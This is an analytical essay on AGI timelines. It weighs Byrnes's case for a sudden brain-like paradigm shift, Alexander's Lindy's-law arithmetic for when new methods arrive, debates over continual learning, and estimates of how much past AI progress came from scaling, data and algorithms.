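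Different learning methods have different scaling curves, as the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. Byrnes expects the next method to differ much more, which would make today's curves irrelevant to it. He guesses that about one consumer gaming card would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

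Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Byrnes's figure is a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²². A high-end gaming card, at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take around three years at full speed, longer than the "many months" Byrnes allows. Ten H100s, the hardware he expects researchers to use, would take about 23 days, reasonably close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. These guesses are loose, but they aren't absurd if the brain is the benchmark. A commenter put the computation of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about 200,000 dollars in 2025. That is 15 times Byrnes's figure but 1.5 percent of GPT-4's.

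Byrnes's most radical premise is that once the new method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models keep improving, the same step takes millions of person-years. Language models became useful early because they copy human writing, but a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess and go. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system impressed anyone, and once it reached human level, it could keep improving with more neurons, more speed and more copies. Byrnes thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most two years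 and could happen within a single training run.

He doesn't claim to know when this will start, but his usual answer is "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050. To support the early end, he points out that the field went from no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that the new method wouldn't require building giant data centres first. He doubts it will take less than five years, given where he thinks researchers are now. His range overlaps heavily with forecasts by people who expect language models to succeed, so the date of AGI alone would not show who was right.

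### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes answers four objections. The most obvious is that if a far better method existed, somebody would already have found it, given the money at stake. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. His main answer is again that the cortex shows important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

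One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from this answer. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect something much better than language models within 5 or 10 years if they fizzled. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a working account. The best reply in the thread was that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments that use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. The person who made that point still gave AGI only about a 20 percent chance of arriving within a decade if current progress fizzled. That caution seems fair, because cheap compute removes one obstacle to finding the algorithm but doesn't show how many others remain.

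The second objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival method gets going. Byrnes disagrees but says he won't argue the point in the essay. This is a large gap, because the rest of the argument matters much less to a forecaster if he's wrong here. The third objection is that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning. He replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they can do with the same amount of compute.

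The last objection is that language models will discover the next method, so it will arrive as part of the present trend. Byrnes expected the models to remain helpful research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He added that he wasn't sure he cared, because he is concerned with the world after the new method arrives, whoever finds it.

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the first objection. This conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. On whether it would have been proved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it for a decade, he wrote, "Maybe! But not necessarily." He thought the proof could be hard to find without being intricate.

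Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It was found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

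This supports Byrnes's narrow point. Able people with every incentive to find a proof failed to do so for 167 years, even though one existed, so a failure to find something is limited evidence that it doesn't exist. The companies were also paying for AI in general, so the result doesn't cleanly test what spending billions on the hypothesis itself would have achieved. The proof doesn't support his hope that hard problems have simple answers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, and that one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians may yet distil something elegant from it.

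The comparison with PyTorch now looks weak. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is more than a programming library could contribute. Claude still needed months of guidance by an expert, and it had failed at the problem that summer, though it improved a bound on a related question (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). If there is a simple core of intelligence to discover, systems like Claude should help researchers find it sooner. Someone who shares Byrnes's other premises therefore has a reason to expect the new method sooner than he did in 2025.

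The proof also refutes the simple form of LeCun's compounding argument. At even one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of a flawless 17-million-line proof would be about 4 in 100 million. Errors can therefore be corrected, at least where a computer can check each step. Nobody has a comparable checker for running a business, so the result doesn't show that a language model could pass Byrnes's test for AGI.

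### How sudden the jump would be

Greenblatt's main objection in the comments is that a poor version of the new method would come before the good one. Researchers would first make it work inefficiently, on a very large cluster and probably in combination with language models. He expects somebody to use far more hardware to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argues that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. One could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, but they took years of research to reach their present state.

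He also examined the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that in go, ten times the training compute improved such programs by about 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled level, 2 standard deviations above the median player, to a strongly superhuman 7.5 would have taken roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI at the level of top humans, he expects slower progress, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

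How serious an obstacle that is depends on where the climb starts. From Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations, it would end at about 8 × 10²⁶, somewhat more than xAI used for Grok 4. A leading laboratory could do that with hardware it already owns. If the first human-level version were a thousand times less efficient, the climb would end at about 8 × 10²⁹, four times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, and the laboratory would have to improve the algorithm on the way. So the disagreement over speed is largely about how efficient the new method would be, compared with the brain, when it first reached human level.

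Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful in itself. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, then a system with six of them should already do something, and researchers might need a long time to find the rest. Somebody else objected that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they add the last piece. Byrnes replied that a half-finished system might work a little, but it would impress nobody until it reached his threshold of doing things that language models can't, and by then it would be nearly complete. His answer gets stronger as language models improve, because a new system then has to do more to impress anyone. It also makes the premise less alarming, since a long period of visible but unfashionable progress could come before the 30 person-years begin.

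Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about mixing methods. Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results earlier by training even a brain-like system on a huge amount of human work, which would make the jump more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. A clever person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. Greenblatt's case seems better, because developers need only find some profitable way to use the data, and they have a strong incentive to look for one.

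In February 2026 Byrnes used the history of language models to judge how quickly a new paradigm would mature. It should mature quickly if researchers soon get close to the best possible version of a new idea, and slowly if that takes thousands of person-years of small improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have probably added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018, and takes this as evidence that a new paradigm would mature quickly. He calls his reading of the history a big "if" and the analogy to a new paradigm not terribly strong evidence. The estimate excludes better data and the techniques that made long contexts possible, which Byrnes counts separately. He thinks better data would hardly matter to a brain-like system.

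Greenblatt allows for a new paradigm. He roughly estimates a 65 percent chance that language models will be the key method behind fully automated AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. He gives about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before that point. He gives a 3 percent chance that a small team with less than 32 H100s' worth of computing power will take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. (Byrnes allows up to two years for this, so the 3 percent estimate doesn't cover his whole view.) A forecaster could agree with Greenblatt on nearly every point above and still put about a third of the probability on something other than scaled-up language models.

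### Learning that lasts

The most specific claim about what language models lack is that they lack continual learning, the ability to update lasting knowledge from experience. A model's knowledge is in its parameters, which developers normally freeze before release. The model can use its context, the text it is currently working with, but it loses anything it picks up there when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia.

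In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that pretraining can't teach a model to keep learning once its parameters are frozen. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, updating its parameters a million times. Someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freezes the transformer. The transformer may well copy how the program plays at a given stage. But to copy the program's improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million parameter updates without updating its own parameters. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a million steps of learning produce is to run them. He applies the same argument to language models, which can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning that took place during that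 month.

A laboratory could actually run his other thought experiment. It would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, and test whether it could solve hard problems that the books don't cover. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't. The concepts depend on one another, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. The model processes its context in a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, which limits how many such steps it can take in a row. He thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because the notes would be more text about concepts the model hasn't absorbed. A student's brain, by contrast, would change as she read the same books.

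Probably the best reply came from a commenter, who pointed out that each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so results from the late layers can return to the early ones. A model that worked out a good explanation of matrices could write it down, and later passes could start from there. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations suited to itself. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought it plausible that scaled-up ones would pass. Nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are relying on intuition.

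The Riemann proof bears on this a little. Millions of lines of a new argument can't have been in Claude's training data, and the later parts of a proof rest on the earlier ones. That suggests a model can build extensively on results outside its parameters when it has a written record and a strict checker. However, Alpöge was there throughout, and he could learn as the work went on. A better test will come when mathematicians understand the proof. It will count strongly against Byrnes's view if they find entirely new concepts and can trace them to Claude, but he can reasonably say he expected the result if they find familiar concepts in a very large new arrangement.

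Even if Byrnes is right about frozen models, developers don't have to leave them frozen. He says in his post that he is not arguing that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he leaves open whether repeatedly retraining the model would work. The obvious difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old knowledge as it learns something new. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes to avoid retraining, arguing that context plus a good external memory is enough for most practical purposes. Another commenter cited February 2026 work from the company Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, which he thinks has to be open-ended and keep building on itself, as when someone spends 20 years becoming a world expert.

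How much continual learning matters depends on what the AI is for. If AGI means matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks, nearly all the concepts it needs are already in books and on the internet. What's missing is mainly things like a firm's odd customs and private code, and memory and occasional retraining might cover much of that. Memory and retraining look much less adequate if the goal is a sealed data centre that produces a century of new science, which is another of Byrnes's examples. The continual-learning argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that frozen models will become superintelligent than to doubt that language models will reach AGI in the 2030s.

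Byrnes had not softened his view by the summer of 2026. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning adds much less to language models than people assume. In an invented example, pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. Pretraining thus doubles the chance 322 times and reinforcement learning only 10 times. Byrnes accepts that the last 10 doublings make the difference between a useless system and a useful one, which is why companies pay for them. That difference surely matters more for forecasting capability, but his point is about where the knowledge comes from. He expects language models to do best where they have both human concepts to copy and automatic checks to train against. Mathematics in Lean has both, so success there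 is weaker evidence against his view than it first appears.

Byrnes still holds that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". When asked what this implies, he was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He admitted that it is tricky to turn the supposed limit into predictions about what future models will and won't do. That makes his view hard to use in a forecast, because a model could take over much skilled work before it did anything he has clearly ruled out.

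## The case that the trend continues through changes of method

People who expect language models to stall still have to forecast when a replacement will arrive. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026 by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes two claims about this. The first is that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm, because important new methods have appeared fairly often. The second is that extrapolating current progress gives the best forecast whether or not a new paradigm is needed, because a new method will probably start about where language models stop working and improve at the same rate. The second claim is much stronger, and Alexander's arithmetic for the first doesn't support it.

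### How a series of methods keeps a trend going

Sceptics often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Alexander agrees in an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but points out that several S-curves in a row can produce one long rise. His example is the airspeed record. Propeller planes got faster until their blade tips approached the speed of sound, where propellers lose efficiency. Turbojets then took over, followed by ramjets. Somebody in 1940 who understood propellers perfectly could still have wrongly predicted that planes would never pass 1,000 kilometres an hour.

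The series ended at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that has stood since 1976. Alexander attributes this to ramjets reaching their limit and a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber in flight, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but nobody paid to turn it into an ordinary aircraft.

So a trend can end for lack of money even when a better method is available. That could happen in AI, where growth in compute already depends on lenders and investors. One commenter on the May essay expected a stall to cause a worldwide economic crash and cut spending on AI by orders of magnitude. Alexander replied that scaling had seemed to stall in 2024 and the economy had not crashed, and that demand for existing models would still justify more data centres. He agreed that a stall of several years would do real damage. A laboratory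 with a promising new method might then struggle to pay for the large experiments needed to show that it works.

The best way to predict where a curve will flatten is to understand what produces it. A good engineer, for example, could have calculated the limit of ramjets. AI forecasters know a lot about the cost of data centres, but much less about why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages. Alexander falls back on Lindy's law for what they can't explain.

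### Lindy's law and its arithmetic

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. In Alexander's example, a visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, because she would have to have arrived at almost the very end of an enormous cycle. If she knows instead that it erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

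Suppose the whole gap between two eruptions lasts T years and the visitor arrives at a random moment, t years into it. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap ends within s more years if T is no greater than t + s, which means that t/T is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

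A commenter objected that this reverses a conditional probability. The reasoning holds for a visitor who arrives at random, before she has read the sign, but it doesn't automatically apply to the number she then reads. To apply it to that number, she needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how long such gaps usually last. The formula follows exactly if the chance that a gap lasts longer than x years is proportional to 1/x. This is a simple case of a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, meaning that very long durations keep a substantial probability.

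The chance is one half when s = t and one quarter when s = t/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander gets a median of nine years until an equally revolutionary method, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. The formula also applies to the trend itself. If the scaling era began in 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026, and its chance of ending within two more years was 2/9, or 22 percent.

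These figures are medians and percentiles. Alexander sometimes says "on average", but under this prior the mean wait is infinite, because the chance of still waiting after s years shrinks too slowly for its sum over all years to converge. For the transformer, there is a 10 percent chance that the wait lasts more than 81 years. Because the rule gives no expected date, anyone combining it with other forecasts has to combine probabilities.

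Alexander concludes that a new paradigm has about a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years, which is roughly when people who trust language models expect AGI. That chance is high enough to make AGI worth worrying about now, even if it needs a new paradigm.

AGI could also arrive by either route, which raises its overall probability. If current methods have a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI by 2035, and a new method has a 25 percent chance of doing so if they fail, the total is 55 percent. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning against a 2020 forecast that put AGI in the 2050s, arguing that if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would probably find something better first. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner, although so far the reason has been faster progress in deep learning rather than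 a new paradigm.

### What the answer depends on

Alexander picks his starting dates from a list of landmarks in the development of modern language models. To choose among them, he asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's models will be. The table applies his formula to four of the landmarks.

| Last advance as big as the one AGI needs | Age in 2026 | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | Chance within 5 years |
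|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in written steps (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71 percent |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36 percent |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24 percent |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8 percent |

The argument works well against LeCun, who expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the field went wrong decades earlier. Alexander considers neural networks a very likely route to AGI because the brain is one, but many commenters replied that brains and artificial networks have little in common. For example, the brain doesn't seem to learn by backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each of a network's parameters. Someone who takes that difference seriously may need to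 use the bottom row.

The steepness of the prior matters about as much. If the chance of lasting longer than x years is proportional to 1/xᵏ instead of 1/x, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^{k}$$

A larger k makes long waits rarer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the mean: expected remaining life is proportional to age. That version requires k to be greater than 1. If expected remaining life equals present age, k is 2, and the median wait for a successor to the transformer falls from 9 years to 3.7. If k is one half, the median rises to 27 years. Across these values of k, the chance of a successor within five years ranges from 20 to 59 percent, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one value. Alexander admits that he doesn't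 know what a Pareto distribution would even mean in the case of AI.

The same formula is known as Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who used it in 1993 to predict how long the journal *Nature* would survive. *Nature* was then 123 years old, and Gott gave it between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, with 95 percent confidence. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Caves finds the success of this prediction unimpressive, since anyone could have written down such a wide interval without analysis. His main complaint is that the rule gives far too much probability to very long durations. Most things face hazards on known time scales, such as a human lifetime, and he thinks the prior should account for them.

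For the transformer, the same 95 percent interval runs from about three months to 351 years. Somebody who knows the field should be able to give a narrower range. Byrnes, for example, guessed "probably 5 to 25 years", based partly on where he thinks research stands. Lindy's law, applied to the transformer on the date of his guess in 2025, would have given that range a probability of only about 37 percent. His guess may well be wrong, but he gave reasons that other people can dispute.

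### Whether past waits predict the next one

Alexander's list has no entry between 1967 and 2010. Commenters suggested several, most often backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. One commenter would have removed the transformer because they saw it as just a clever improvement to earlier recurrent networks. Another pointed out that support vector machines and random forests were the most fashionable methods in machine learning for years, but aren't on the list because language models don't descend from them.

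That last omission is the most serious. Alexander drew up the list knowing which methods had succeeded, so it includes only the advances that led to them. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know which of the next few exciting methods will lead to AGI and which, like random forests, won't. The wait for the method that AGI needs is therefore probably longer than the wait for the next method that looks important. AGI might also need more than one new method. If advances as big as the transformer came at a constant rate, with a median wait of nine years, the median wait for two of them would be about 22 years.

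The rule gives uneven results on Alexander's own list. In 2007, 40 years after the landmark of 1967, it would have given only a 7 percent chance of another within three years, and the next came in 2010. In 2011 it would have predicted another within about a year, with a 14 percent chance of a wait of six years or more, and the wait was six years. These two misses don't refute the rule, which is bound to be right on average for someone who asks at random moments. But people mostly wonder about the next paradigm during a boom, soon after a breakthrough, when the elapsed time is unusually short and so makes the forecast too short.

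The time since the last discovery may also be irrelevant. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate, the expected wait for the next one depends only on the average gap, however long ago the last one was. The gaps on Alexander's list average about 14 years, which would give a median wait of just under 10 years and a 25 percent chance of a discovery within 4. These figures are close to those Alexander gets from the transformer's age. However, the gaps since 2010 average less than 5 years, which would bring the median wait down to about 3. Hindsight may also explain part of that apparent acceleration, because smaller advances are easier to remember when they are recent.

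Alexander considers whether new paradigms are getting harder to find. He replies that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But a roughly constant gap is a reason to forecast from the average gap instead of Lindy's law. If buses come every 20 minutes, a passenger who has waited 17 minutes should expect one soon, whereas under Lindy's law she would expect to wait another 17.

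He also thinks that the growing number of AI researchers will speed things up, so he calls his estimate "a useful upper bound". The effect could be large. If total research effort had grown by 25 percent a year since the transformer appeared, and continued to grow at that rate, researchers would match the effort of those nine years in less than three. That would be the median wait if discoveries depend on effort rather than time, and if the next one is no harder to find than the last. Nobody knows whether either condition holds, so "upper bound" is too strong a term for his estimate.

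### Whether a new method would resume at the old rate

Alexander's second claim depends on how laboratories behave. He argues that while larger language models keep producing gains, the leading companies have no reason to risk money on a new paradigm. If scaling stops producing them, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals. One of these will work, he predicts, and scaling will continue from where it left off.

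Lindy's law doesn't support this story. If language models stall in 2028 and no successor has appeared, the transformer will be 11 years old, so the rule gives a median wait of 11 more years and only an 8 percent chance of a successor within a year. Alexander therefore needs a separate reason to expect a quick recovery. When a commenter asked for one, he pointed to an older argument by Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, roughly that the right method tends to appear once there is enough compute to make it work. The commenter read it and wasn't persuaded. Backpropagation, for example, could apparently have spread at least a decade earlier than it did, without any more compute.

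Some researchers are already looking for a replacement. Small companies can't afford to compete on scale, so scaling is in effect not an option for them. Sutskever, LeCun and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, have each raised more than a billion dollars for companies looking beyond today's language models. If a good replacement were easy to find, we might expect one of these groups to have found it. The big laboratories would bring far more compute to the search, though, and everyone else could easily have missed a method that works only at large scale.

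A few months of confusion might not show up in the trend. One commenter noted that progress would stall first in pretraining, and that laboratories can keep improving an existing base model with later training for a year or more. That gives them some time to find a new method before their products stop improving.

The historical record partly supports Alexander. In his February essay, he counts only two kinks in AI progress trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. By this count, the transformer caused no kink. A forecaster who extended the trend and ignored every change of method would have done fairly well, erring mainly by expecting too little progress.

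However, neither kink followed a long stall, so the record doesn't show how quickly AI recovers from one. The 2010 change was also in how much compute developers used, which isn't a direct measure of what their systems could do. And every method since 2010 has kept gradient descent as its basic way of learning, so the record is weak evidence about a change as deep as the one Byrnes expects.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes rejects the idea that the old rate would resume, writing that "after the new paradigm, all bets are off". He expects language models to level off and the new method to look irrelevant for a while, then overtake them almost at once. If he is right, a forecast that extends the old trend would predict too much progress during the stall and far too little afterwards.

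Competition supports half of Alexander's claim. Companies will switch to a new method when it starts to do better than language models, so it should come into use near the level where language models stopped. But competition doesn't determine how fast the method will improve from there. A commenter made much the same point: new paradigms range from interesting but useless to transformative, and nothing ensures that the next will be just good enough to restore the old rate of growth. A forecaster can reasonably assume by default that a new method will start near the old one's level, but should be much less sure of its rate of improvement.

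### If AI systems find the next method

If AI systems do more and more AI research, they may themselves discover the successor to language models. The change of method would then be a product of the current trend, even if it ended the use of language models. Alexander expects the field to grow faster once AI can contribute. If AI tripled the speed of the search, his median of nine years would become three, and his 25 percent point would fall from three years to one.

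Byrnes's first reply, that language models will remain ordinary research tools, has been harder to maintain since the Riemann proof. His second, that it may not matter who finds the new method, reflects his priorities. He sees the world before the shift as "a lesser problem", one that nearly all safety researchers already work on. That is a sensible way to choose his own work, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. If language models speed up the search for their replacement, someone who considers them a dead end should still expect AGI sooner each time the models improve.

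*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* offers a better objection. A model trained to do what deep-learning researchers do now will make the same kinds of improvement faster. This leads to unlimited progress only if those improvements would eventually have led there anyway. Ruthenis thinks they wouldn't, because unlimited progress is possible only on tasks where success is easy to verify.

Work on a new learning algorithm is only partly easy to check. An AI system can train a small network with each candidate algorithm and measure how much data it needs, but small experiments can't establish whether an advantage will last at large scale, or whether a method that looks poor would do well there, as transformers did in computer vision. A commenter on Alexander's essay mentioned a paper from that week in which a small laboratory had apparently cut the data and compute needed for training by a factor of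 100 to 1,000. Another replied that most papers like this don't work in practice. An automated search would produce many more such candidates, and someone would still have to pay for the large training runs needed to find the few good ones. AI will probably speed up the search more than Ruthenis allows, but less than it speeds up research that small experiments can settle.

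## What has driven AI progress so far

Forecasters who expect the trend to continue even if methods change are using past progress to predict future progress, so the causes of past progress matter. If most of it came from larger training runs, forecasters mainly need to know whether companies can keep paying for them. If much of it came from new methods, the forecast also depends on whether researchers keep finding them.

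### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Algorithmic efficiency rises as the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed 103 transformers and 127 models of older kinds. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

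Between 2012 and 2023, these gains compounded to a factor of about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore accounted for a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute, and larger training runs for the rest.

This division assumes that an innovation improves efficiency by the same factor at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the actual advantage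 was 7.9-fold. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They found much of the rest by training models of several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. Most later refinements of the transformer did not become more useful with scale in this way. Besides the transformer itself, the big exception was Chinchilla's advice on balancing model size against data, which makes little difference to small training runs but a lot to large ones.

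Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 compute levels and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling another 3.7, which together make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the extrapolation is very long. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla, so a small error in the measured slopes would produce a very large error in the result. Ho's team had estimated the gain from the transformer at only about sevenfold, or two years of ordinary efficiency gains. Scale dependence would explain part of the disagreement, since an average over models of many sizes should be well below a figure for the largest.

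If an innovation's value depends on scale, there may be no single answer to how much progress came from scaling and how much from invention. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. In this example, it improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory adopts it at the smaller scale and then grows to the larger one. Its final model is as good as one the old design would produce with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so effective compute has grown 400,000-fold.

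There are two ways to divide up that growth:

| When the invention gets its credit | Invention | Scaling | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, before compute grows | 1.1 | about 364,000 | 400,000 |
| At the end, after compute grows | 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

Both rows are correct. The first credits scaling with more than the 100,000-fold increase in hardware use, because extra compute also made the invention more valuable. The second credits the invention with a gain that nobody could have obtained from it when it first appeared.

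Growth in compute probably explains a good deal of the algorithmic progress that researchers have measured. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, and notable models' compute budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year. Researchers comparing each year's models with an LSTM would therefore have measured steady progress even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Much of that progress would have disappeared if they had used the original transformer as the baseline. This fits Byrnes's estimate that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than a factor of ten.

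Efficiency gains depend partly on growth in compute, because existing innovations help more at larger scales. If spending on compute slows after 2030, measured efficiency gains should slow too. A forecast that lets compute level off but keeps efficiency improving 2.7-fold a year is probably too optimistic.

Better data has also driven much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, trained the combinations on up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain of about 44-fold is equivalent to halving the compute needed for the same performance every 13 months, near the slow end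 of Ho's interval.

In 2019, the training data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were starting with scrapes of the whole internet and training classifiers to predict which pages would help a model. That was real progress, but few people would call better filtering of web pages a new paradigm.

The result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large model trained on only the best pages has to repeat them many times, which makes it worse. Patel and Han also think most model research shouldn't be valued by its efficiency gains, because its main contribution was to stop large training runs from failing. A technique that keeps a network stable across 100,000 chips may save no compute in a small experiment, but the large run wouldn't happen without it.

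### Reasoning models and the capability index

These estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out reinforcement learning, the change that improved capabilities most in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

To judge how large a gap of 22 points is, one needs to know how such scores work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, places models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the score as

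$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. If a is 1, a model one unit more capable should get 73 percent right, and a model two units more capable should get 88 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so it can compare an old model and a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as a chain of other models tested on overlapping benchmarks connects them.

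Epoch AI then rescales the results so that GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ points, going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. A straight line on the index therefore partly reflects how the statistical model is built, and if the slope doubles, AI isn't necessarily improving twice as fast.

Still, the slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared, and has since been about 14 points a year. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and the 22-point gain between them would have taken about three years at half that rate. (Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 rather than 149, which makes little difference here.) The faster pace continued with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of 13 points a year from o3.

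One of the four measures Epoch AI checked for acceleration, based on results from WeirdML V2, showed none. A single straight line best fit its whole history. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such tight conditions. If that's right, this new training stage sped up progress mainly on the kinds of work developers trained models to do, and progress on other kinds may not have sped up.

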